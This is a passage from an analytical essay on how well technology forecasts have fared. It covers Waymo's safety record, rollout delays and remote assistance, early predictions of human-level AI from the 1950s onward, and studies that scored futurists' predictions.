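Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, pointed out to Zipper that two deaths in 127 million miles is a worse rate than the American average of about one in 80 million. Two deaths are far too few to settle the matter, because they are compatible with any true rate from about 0.2 to 5.7 deaths per 100 million miles, and the human rate lies well inside that range. The comparison is also unfair to Waymo in one respect. It counts a death in a crash between a Waymo and a human driver against Waymo's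 miles alone, whereas the national figures count a death in a crash between two human drivers against the miles of both cars.

Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, conceded in January 2026 that the company had driven too few miles to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon, thinks a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles. Waymo added roughly 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace it would reach 2 billion in a little under nine years, or sooner if its fleet grows.

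The evidence on injuries is much stronger. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Waymo's most recent peer-reviewed study with a published journal reference, covers 56.7 million miles. It found significantly fewer injury crashes, airbag crashes and serious-injury crashes than human drivers had on the same kinds of road in the same places. There were 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo uses the same methods for the newer figures on its website.

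The company's own researchers produced most of this work. An outside check, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo still had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, although the advantage was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did 4% worse. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, adjusted for Waymo driving more than most people do late at night, when crash rates are higher.

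| Study | Who did it | Driverless miles | All injury crashes | Serious-injury or fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | Independent | About 50 million | 81% fewer | – |
| Scanlon and colleagues | Waymo | 127 million | 82% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Waymo's website | Waymo | 271.3 million | 82% fewer | 95% fewer |

The last figure means Waymo had about three serious crashes where average human drivers would have had 58. Even if the benchmark were off by half, Waymo would still have had far fewer.

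These results apply to the driving Waymo does. The human benchmark on its website leaves out freeways, and the cities have no appreciable snow. Liu objects that the cars have mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Koopman adds that a software update could make the cars more dangerous overnight. He would restart the count of miles after every major update, and under that rule Waymo might never accumulate enough.

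### Computing power, maps and vehicles

A self-driving car has to carry its own computer, which limits the size of the neural network that drives it, but there is little evidence that this limit caused much of the delay. By one rough estimate from 2023, Tesla's onboard chip drew about 36 watts. Over ten hours of driving, this comes to 0.36 kilowatt-hours, or less than 1% of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery. A computer drawing ten times as much power would use about 6.5%, and one drawing a hundred times as much would use about 65%. Developers therefore had room for one tenfold increase in power but not two, unless chips became more efficient. The extra chips would also have made the car more expensive.

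The need to map and test each new area also slowed the spread of self-driving cars. Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and it opens each new city in stages. The cars first drive with a specialist aboard, then without one but carrying only employees, then with members of the public from an interest list, and finally with anyone who has the app. In Dallas, the last step took six months. Freeways require another round of tests. A company can work on several cities at once, but it cannot release the service everywhere on one day, the way it could release a phone app.

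Limits on where self-driving cars may drive also cause failures. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. In March 2026, a passenger in Miami reported that a Waymo braked hard across a freeway on-ramp at the edge of its permitted area and stayed there for 45 minutes. Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that other drivers caused most of them. Almost all the mistakes it attributed to Waymo involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long.

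New vehicles also need testing. In July 2026, Waymo still had a specialist aboard when it drove the Hyundai it plans to add to its fleet. It is hard to say how much a shortage of cars has held Waymo back, but the large share of empty miles in California suggests that it had enough cars to meet demand there, at least in the summer of 2026.

### Regulation, the pandemic and two crashes

California's 2012 law on driverless cars required a person at the wheel. In mid-2023, the state's Public Utilities Commission postponed a vote on whether Waymo could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. In August 2026, the commission approved an expansion that, by Hubbard's count, covers 18 counties, up from the five in Waymo's previous filing. Permits clearly affected where and when Waymo could carry passengers, but they don't explain why it still had safety staff in its cars in Phoenix in 2019.

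The pandemic explanation has the same limitation. Christiano thought the pandemic had been a major setback for ride-hailing, and it may well have slowed expansion from 2020 to 2022. But it cannot explain the failure of forecasts for dates before 2020, and Waymo opened its first driverless service to the public during it.

RAND warned in 2016 that the backlash from an early crash could be great enough to stop the industry. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and Uber suspended its road tests. The Cruise accident in 2023 was not fatal, but it changed the industry more. The crash exposed a flaw in Cruise's software, but the company lost trust it needed to keep operating because it was not candid. Cruise settled with the victim for roughly $10 million, California regulators fined it, and its closure left Waymo with no American competitor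 of similar size.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. By nightfall, stationary Waymos were blocking many busy intersections.

Waymo's explanation, which Brooks reprints, is that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power outage, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some waited in the road for an answer. Waymo suspended the service and told the cars to park. It had introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution, and said they had worked in smaller outages. It later gave the cars information about outages so that they could act more decisively.

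Brooks faulted Waymo for having too few people on duty and for leaving what looked to him like a debugging feature in a product already in wide use. He found it odd that the company responded by making the cars request these checks less often, since one would hope that engineers had resolved the need for them before deploying the cars on a large scale.

The power cut showed that many cars can need help at once, which average figures don't reflect. On an ordinary day, only a few need help at any one time, so a small staff can serve a large fleet. In a power cut, hundreds of cars run into the same difficulty within minutes. Human taxi drivers also slow down when the traffic lights fail, but each decides when to go. A similar fleet-wide failure may have happened in Wuhan, China, in April 2026, when Apollo Go robotaxis stopped all over the city, some of them on freeways, and several crashes appear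 to have followed. Testing cars individually, however long it lasted, would not show how a fleet behaves when every car has the same problem.

### The freeway pause of May to July 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Curry's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 13 incidents at freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area the following April and May. In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs that said a ramp was closed. In the Bay Area, some entered lanes where construction was under way, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

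*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, explains why cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed. In some circumstances the software failed to recognise the zone, and in others it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

Waymo took its whole fleet off freeways in May but kept operating on city streets, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that the cars began returning to freeways on 29 July, starting in Phoenix. The withdrawal was the company's sixth recall. Earlier recalls dealt with flooded roads and stopped school buses.

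Construction zones make up a small part of all freeway driving, and this fault led to a pause only after five or six months of public service. By then nearly 4,000 cars had the same software. A flaw in shared software can ground a whole fleet, whereas one human driver's mistake is no reason to take every other driver off the road. But Waymo could also repair every car with one update, which it did in a little over two months.

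### What the remote-assistance figures show

In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo reported 161,824 stops in California at which its remote staff helped a car, or about 4 for every 100 rides. Hubbard found 4.9 such stops per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter.

These figures show that the cars do not manage entirely on their own. They also suggest that the need for human help was growing in proportion to the fleet, though two quarters are too short a period to establish a trend. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether robotaxis make money. If that rate stays flat, a company that doubles its mileage needs about twice the help.

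The figures do not show that 4% of rides fail, because some stops happen while a car is empty and one ride can include several. If stops are spread evenly over the miles driven, only about 2 stops per 100 rides occur with a passenger aboard. The totals also combine stops where the car was about to make a mistake with stops where it requested confirmation of a correct decision, and these have very different implications for safety.

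Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a company should not call its cars safe without disclosing how much "human babysitting" they receive. She is right that the published crash rates describe the cars and the remote staff together. Passengers mostly care about that combined safety, but judging how close the software is to replacing a driver requires knowing the reason for each stop, which Waymo has not published. Zipper describes the staff as backup drivers who occasionally take the controls, whereas Waymo, in its account of the power cut, describes them as answering questions. Waymo cites an audit by the German firm TÜV SÜD, which concluded that the company's remote assistance follows industry best practice.

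### Which causes forecasters left out

Some causes of the delay made the technology hard to build, some made it hard to prove safe, and others slowed its spread once it worked. The forecasters quoted earlier allowed for some of these causes.

| Group | Cause | Who allowed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Rare and varied failures | Brin, in part |
| Technical difficulty | Limited computing power in the car | None |
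| Proof of safety | Years of testing before release | Musk (two to three years), McKinsey |
| Roll-out | Opening one limited area at a time | McKinsey, Urmson in 2019 |
| Roll-out | Remote staff, and faults that affect a whole fleet | None |
| Roll-out | The pandemic and the loss of trust after crashes | None |

Musk allowed time for testing, and his forecast failed mainly because he badly underestimated how hard autonomy was. Lyft's John Zimmer would have been wrong even if the technology had arrived on time, because he left almost no time for roll-out. McKinsey's forecast, the most accurate of those made before 2018, allowed for both proof of safety and a gradual roll-out.

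Christiano's bet gives a rough idea of how much each stage contributed. After he made his 60% forecast in April 2016, Waymo took four and a half years to open a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs, and almost five and a half more to reach ten cities. The stages overlap, since engineers were still improving the cars after 2020 and San Francisco is harder to drive in than a suburb of Phoenix. Even so, more than half of the wait came after the first public service opened, so a forecaster who had correctly predicted when the cars would first work without a driver could have missed the ten-city date by years.

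## Predictions of human-level AI from the 1950s to 2015

Sceptics of short timelines can also point to a failed forecast much older than those about self-driving cars. Some founders of AI research expected machines to match human intelligence by about 1980, and they were wrong by decades. The standing joke that human-level AI has been 20 years away ever since is only partly true. Most researchers in a 1972 poll expected to wait more than 20 years, and hardly any expert published a date for the next two decades.

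### What the founders of the field predicted

In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many famous predictions to their original sources. Some were as bold as their reputation, and others were less bold.

Herbert Simon, one of the first AI researchers, said in a 1957 talk that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". He set no date for this, but he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics valued. The chess prediction took 40 years to come true. The popular list *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* notes that the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

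Simon's best-known claim, from 1960, is that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. People who quote it usually leave out the passage that follows, in which he expected humans to keep the jobs where they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and some face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind. But people could keep jobs where they had a comparative advantage even if machines were able to do every job. Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do by 1980 was badly wrong.

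The mathematician I. J. Good made the most explicit forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or until some time between 1972 and 1989. This estimate assumed that the machine would arrive within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He expected the machine to design a better one, setting off an "explosion" in science, and in 1962 he guessed that the explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he was predicting an "ultraintelligent machine", one far beyond any human at every intellectual activity, for about 1994, give or take ten years. The 1962 and 1970 forecasts are for slightly different events, but his central date was 16 years away in the first and 24 years away in the second.

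Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967 he made a firmer prediction, writing that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

The most extreme forecast from these years is probably not genuine. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach's article also misspelled Shakey, the Stanford robot it was about, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". It claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months, when the robot could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that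 an intelligent system might take from four to 400 years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky saying so before 1981, and Minsky may have misremembered in his own favor. However, McCarthy was already giving a range of five to 500 years in 1972.

| Year | Forecaster | Prediction | Date implied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | Computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 30 years late |
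| 1959 | Good | "Really useful artificial brain", if within a century | 1972–89 | Missed |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines capable of any human work | 1980 | Missed |
| 1962 | Good | Machine-led explosion in science | 1978 | Missed |
| 1965 | Good | Ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" | By 2000 | Did not happen |
| 1967 | Minsky | Problem of AI substantially solved | About the 1990s | Missed |
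| 1970 | Minsky, according to *Life* | Machine with average human intelligence | 1973–78 | Missed, but he denied the quotation |
| 1970 | Good | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Missed |

### The 1972 poll

People who publish predictions have chosen to speak up, and those who expect nothing dramatic have less reason to do so. A poll also reaches the quieter ones. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported on a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI. One question asked how long it would take to build a computing system with adult human-level intelligence. By Muehlhauser's reading of the results, 27% answered 20 years or less, 32% answered 20 to 50 years, and 42% answered more than 50 years. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

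The people who said 20 years or less had been proved wrong by 1992, and those who said 20 to 50 years were proved wrong by 2022. The largest group was right that human-level AI would take more than 50 years. But their answer, like Rodney Brooks's "no earlier than" dates for driverless taxis, could be proved wrong only if the technology came early.

*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace 2015) puts the median prediction in Michie's poll at 50 years until human-level AI, longer than the 30 to 40 years typical of later surveys. The poll seems to have offered only five options, with none between 20 and 50 years, so a respondent who thought 35 had to round up or down. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. But 63 people answered, while the main collection of such forecasts has only about a dozen individual predictions from before 1980. The poll is the best evidence of what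 researchers believed at the time, and most of them did not expect human-level AI within 20 years.

It doesn't show what they would have said in 1960. The field began with a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, and by 1972 its members may have lowered their expectations after 16 years of slower progress than they had hoped for.

### From the first disappointment to the expert-system boom

Muehlhauser dates the peak of optimism to 1956–1973. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that computers could not translate general scientific text and would not be able to soon, and the government stopped funding translation projects. The British government used the mathematician James Lighthill's survey *Artificial Intelligence* (1973) to justify ending its support for AI research at all but two universities. Historians of AI disagree about exactly when optimism faded, but those Muehlhauser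 read agree that by the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard human-level AI would be.

Another boom followed in the early 1980s. It was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to one narrow task, though sceptics sometimes count it as a second failed promise of human-level AI. The first commercial success, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for computers and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

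Many people expected too much of these products, but few experts were promising a machine with general intelligence, though Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with the question of whether researchers were on the verge of "genuine intelligence" in a computer, but most of it described how limited the programs were. At a panel discussion in 1984, senior researchers warned their colleagues against inflated expectations and introduced the term "AI winter" for what might follow. The disappointment that followed is a reason to be cautious when forecasting profits from AI. It is much weaker evidence about forecasts of human-level AI, because hardly anyone was making them.

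### Whether AI has always been 20 years away

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the joke against a database of predictions. Two researchers for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature from 1950 onward and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which included a timeline for its arrival. Stuart Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single date, using the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. Some forecasters had given dates only for partial or superintelligent AI, and he used those dates unadjusted.

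The predictions clustered around dates 16 to 25 years ahead. That range included 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). But nearly two-thirds of all predictions fell outside it, and gaps of 50 years between forecasts were common. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, as only 12 of 55 forecasters chose a date within five years of their expected death. Because the forecasts varied so widely, and experts' predictions seemed similar to those of non-experts, they concluded that expertise had added nothing and that everyone should be far less certain about AI timelines.

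The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The two men had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model or an argument. An expert who gave reasons could therefore end up among the non-experts, and five people, including Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the forecasters again by what they did:

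| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect AGI in 10 to 25 years, though both groups were small. They may have known more about AGI, or they may have chosen to work on it because they were already optimistic.

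AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, also cleaned the data. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* omits duplicates, survey results and predictions about other things, adds a few predictions that the original had missed, and contains 65 in total. The median prediction put AI 30 years ahead, and all six predictions from before 1980 put it sooner than that. If the early forecasters had been no more optimistic than the later ones, each would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been only 1.6%. The early forecasters were therefore probably unusually optimistic. Forecasts made between 1980 and 2000 look much like later ones. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteer a prediction tend to give a date roughly ten years earlier than similar people do in surveys, so a collection of public statements makes a field look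 more optimistic than it is.

Armstrong and Sotala also argued that recent predictions probably shared the flaws of the 15 that had already failed, because both sets put AI a similar number of years away. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1990 a third of forecasters said AI was 10 years away, a third said 20 and a third said 30. By 2012 the first two groups have failed, but it is too early to judge the third. A list of known failures will therefore contain too many short forecasts, whatever methods the forecasters used, so comparing it with a list of all forecasts reveals little about whether the recent ones are any good.

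The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from three sources: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. One of those futurists had co-founded MIRI, which commissioned the collection. Researchers with contacts in machine learning might have found different predictions.

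The joke is thus a fair description of the founders and of many later futurists and AGI researchers, but it doesn't fit the 1972 respondents or most other AI researchers in the data well. The collection contains only three individual predictions from 1971 to 1992, too few to judge whether the joke fits that period.

A forecaster who always says human-level AI is 20 years away may be reasonable. Someone who gives it a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year will put the median arrival date 20 years away in 1960, 1990 and 2015. Decades without success are a reason to lower the 3.4%, but working out how much to lower it takes a separate calculation.

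### Dreyfus and other early doubters

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published the most substantial early criticism of AI in a 1965 report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. AI researchers of the time mostly tried to reproduce thought by having a computer apply explicit rules to symbols. Dreyfus argued that people rely on a sense of context and relevance that such rules don't capture. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak, but he judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

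Michie's article illustrates the difficulty with an example from the researcher Terry Winograd. If councilmen refuse women a permit to demonstrate because "they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen, but if the reason is that "they advocated revolution", it refers to the women. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a program needs some knowledge of councils and revolutions to tell who is meant. Michie thought the knowledge required for this covered almost every part of social and political life.

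Dreyfus often called a task impossible for a "digital computer" when, on Muehlhauser's reading, he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day. Taken literally, his claims failed, since digital computers now translate well and resolve pronouns like Winograd's. But they do it with neural networks that learn from examples rather than with hand-written rules, so his criticism of those rules still holds. His doubts about chess are harder to defend. He thought that searching through possible moves could not match a strong player's ability to focus on a few promising ones, yet Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely by searching through moves at enormous speed.

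Showing that current methods won't work does not establish how long it will take to find better ones. Dreyfus predicted AI's progress in the 1970s well, but his report gave no reason to expect human-level AI in 2030 rather than 2130.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was also doubtful. At an event in 1961, he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might require a new type of computer, in which no component had a simple job and each function was spread across many components. Neural networks work much like this, although they run on ordinary digital chips. At the same event, John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers, asked "how long do we have to wait?" after listening to McCarthy and Minsky argue for optimism.

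Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the optimists if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to them. He thinks that after more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, though he admits this is hard to know in hindsight. If he is right, a careful outsider in the 1960s could have found specific technical reasons for doubt without relying on a general rule about confident people.

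### What the early forecasters had to go on

The founders had programs that worked on small problems, and they underestimated how much harder the large ones would be. Many of their programs searched through possibilities, and the number of possibilities multiplies with every step, which researchers called the combinatorial explosion. With ten options at each step, there are 1,000 ways to take three steps and 10 billion ways to take ten, so a program that solves a three-step puzzle in a second would need about four months for a ten-step one.

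Knowledge of a subject can reduce the number of possibilities a program has to search. Michie describes DENDRAL, a program that identified organic compounds from laboratory measurements. The formula of one compound allowed 11,428,365 structures. DENDRAL's knowledge of chemistry, combined with one kind of measurement, cut these to 22,366, and a second kind of measurement left only one. DENDRAL did better than chemists with doctorates on certain classes of compound. But this knowledge was of no use for chess or translation, and a program for everyday conversation would have needed knowledge of nearly everything.

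Some founders also believed that chess contained the essence of intelligence, and that a program that mastered it would be most of the way to general intelligence. Others expected scientists to work out how people think within a few years. Both groups misjudged what remained to be done, as did those who concluded from successful desert trials that self-driving cars were nearly ready. Car developers could at least compare their failures per mile with a target, the crash rate of human drivers, while AI researchers had no comparable number.

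Researchers also didn't have much of a trend to extrapolate. Michie wrote in 1973 that an "objective basis" for predicting the rate of progress was "lacking at present", and Good described his 1978 date as a guess. They knew computers were getting faster, but had little idea how fast a computer would have to be for human-level AI. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A Samsung Galaxy S6, a smartphone from 2015, is about 2.9 million times as fast as that machine.

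The three predictions from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, extrapolated the measured growth of computing power to the point where it would match their own estimates for the human brain. If the estimate for the brain is right, this method can show when the hardware will be powerful enough, but not when anyone will know how to program it. Armstrong and Sotala make a similar distinction between progress that takes only money and hard work, which people predict fairly well, and progress that needs new ideas, which they don't. A forecast based on computing power is therefore reliable only if there is a good case that no new ideas are needed.

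The failed predictions of Simon, Good and Minsky are good evidence against trusting an expert's feeling about when human-level AI will arrive. They are weaker evidence against forecasts that extrapolate time horizons, although those forecasts also lack a known time horizon at which AI would reach human level.

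## How forecasts of other technologies have scored

The early forecasts of driverless cars and human-level AI are well known partly because so many of them failed. Measuring how often technology forecasts fail, and in which direction, requires collecting a whole set and scoring every one. The few researchers who have done this report hit rates from 3% to 76%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted as a hit. Their results are good evidence that forecasts of new inventions often predict them too soon, but much weaker evidence about forecasts that predict them too late, because few of the researchers looked for any.

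### Forecasts for 2000 and 2020

The best-known set of forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. It lists 100 innovations that they called "very likely" in the last third of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale and counted it as accurate if the average rating fell in the top two grades. About 45 of the 100 were accurate by this measure. The experts gave their highest ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The lowest went to human hibernation, cheap and effective ground-based missile defence, and mining with nuclear explosives.

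Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, worked out how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. Their statement that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their main list is ambiguous. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at even money "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they presumably gave every item on the main list a probability above 83%. Fewer than half of those items happened, and Muehlhauser concluded that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident.

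The 45% figure is hard to interpret. The judges disagreed widely about how many of the innovations had occurred, especially where the wording was vague, as in "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Nobody asked other experts to rate the same list in 1967, so there is no way to tell whether an ordinary engineer would have done better or worse.

Forecasts of military technology did much better in Kott and Perconti (2018), *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. Kott and Perconti, who held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from works written in the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller. Ten senior civilian Army scientists each judged forecasts in subjects they knew. They could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

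Kott and Perconti set a low standard for success, counting a forecast as fully true if, in any developed country, the technology had passed its tests as a finished prototype, was on sale, or was in experimental use. A forecast of driverless cars by 2020 would have passed, because Waymo opened its service in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. But they also removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available", which made the forecasts harder to meet. They left out any statement too vague to judge, which probably raised the average score, since writers who give technical details tend to know the subject.

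### Three science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to test the common view that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. He needed people who had thought about technology but had not become famous for being right about it, and he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. At his request, the consultancy Arb Research searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and paid contractors to help score them. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

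| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out ambiguous | Share right, counting ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty, meaning how far it departed from what people expected at the time. On the difficult ones, Asimov was right 48% of the time and Clarke 58%, while Heinlein was right on 1 of 17. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read books, and that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein predicted both that medicine would conquer the common cold and that doctors would still be looking for a cure, which guaranteed him one correct prediction.

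Most of the predictions had no date. Arb usually assigned these the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions, so some may not have been due when they were scored. Karnofsky concluded that Asimov's record was impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad, and that their combined record was mediocre but far from hopeless.

### Why a stricter grader found much lower scores

A software engineer reached a far harsher verdict when he graded a different group, drawn from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He took their predictions as written. Patrick Dixon, who wrote a 1998 book on future trends, scored 10%. Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, or 4 out of 59, and the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the first part of a 1997 book. Most of the others had made predictions that were too vague or too far in the future to score. For contrast, he added people he remembered as good predictors,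 including a programmer who got about half his predictions right. He acknowledged that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison.

The verdicts differ partly because they cover different people. Professional futurists sell bold visions, and Kurzweil in particular expected exponential growth in almost everything. Another reason is that Karnofsky set near misses aside, while the engineer counted them as misses. Counting them as misses lowers the three writers' scores by only 4 to 9 percentage points, as the table shows. The engineer also refused to grade some statements that Arb had marked as right, including a prediction that the effects of waste and pollution would become more apparent, which he considered a safe bet that an existing trend would continue.

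The score for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions depends heavily on how the ratings are counted. Volunteers organised by Stuart Armstrong rated 105 of the predictions from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Karnofsky grouped "weakly true" with "true" and "weakly false" with "false", and reported that the false group was almost three times as large as the true one, which would make about a quarter of the verdicts favourable. The engineer averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only three, or 3%, rounded to "true". The engineer's figure is the better guide to whether Kurzweil's predictions can be relied on as written, while Karnofsky's is more useful for judging whether he was roughly on the right track.

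The two men also asked different questions. Karnofsky asked whether thoughtful people can make interesting long-range predictions that have a reasonable chance of being right. He treated whether they knew how uncertain they were as a separate question, and he thinks people often get 40–50% of such predictions right while presenting them as near certainties. The engineer asked which methods a reader should trust. He found that good predictors knew their subject in detail and examined their own mistakes, while poor ones applied one or two big ideas to everything. On both accounts, a forecaster can be badly overconfident and still worth listening to. For example, if the predictions someone gives a 90% chance come true 45% of the time, a listener can still use them by halving the stated probability.

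### Whether the misses were early or late

A list of things that will exist by 2000 can be wrong only if some of them don't exist by then. If an invention arrives 20 years before the deadline, the forecast still counts as a success, and inventions that nobody predicted never appear on the list. Rodney Brooks's "no earlier than" dates for driverless taxis have the opposite limitation, because they can be wrong only if the taxis arrive too early. Kott and Perconti call the failure to count unforeseen technologies a profound limitation of their own study and of the field. They point out that a country can suffer as badly from a weapon it did not foresee as from one it expected and never got.

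Three of the summarised studies can detect both forecasts that were too early and forecasts that were too late. Fye and colleagues (2013) took forecasts that named a year and accepted an error of up to 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years either way and a 20-year forecast by six. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. Paul Christiano's forecast of robotaxis in ten cities would have narrowly failed this test if his deadline is treated as a single predicted date, because the robotaxis took 37% longer than he had allowed.

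Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) checked 18 forecasts about mental health care made in 1981. Nine said that something would happen by 2011 and nine said that something would not, and 13 of the 18 were right. Halal (2013) reports on TechCast, a project that forecasts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Its ten-year forecasts had an average error of "+3/−1 years". If the plus sign means that the technology came late, the forecasts were modestly optimistic, and their errors were small compared with those of Musk or Simon.

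| Scored by | Forecasts | Years ahead | Right | What counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 | About 45% | Good average rating from eight experts |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | 20–30 | 76% | Finished prototype, sale or trial use; partial credit |
| Fye and colleagues | Events with a stated year | Up to 10 | 38–39% | Within 30% of the forecast's length |
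| Fye and colleagues | Events with a stated year | 11 or more | 14% | Within 30% of the forecast's length |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 health-care scenarios | 30 | 72% | Happened, or did not, as forecast |
| Arb Research | 458 predictions by three writers | 30 or more | 32–47% | Clearly right; ambiguous cases left out |
| The software engineer | Predictions by three futurists | Varied | 3–10% | True as written |

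These percentages cannot be averaged into a base rate. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) studied old forecasts of ten years or more and found it difficult to learn much of value from them. Many were too imprecise to judge, and the information needed to check even the precise ones could be hard to find. He also doubted that past exercises were comparable with forecasts by people who, like him and his colleagues, train themselves to give calibrated probabilities. The same doubt applies to comparing the AI Futures Project's forecasts with those of Kahn, Asimov and Kurzweil, who did not publish a probability for each year.

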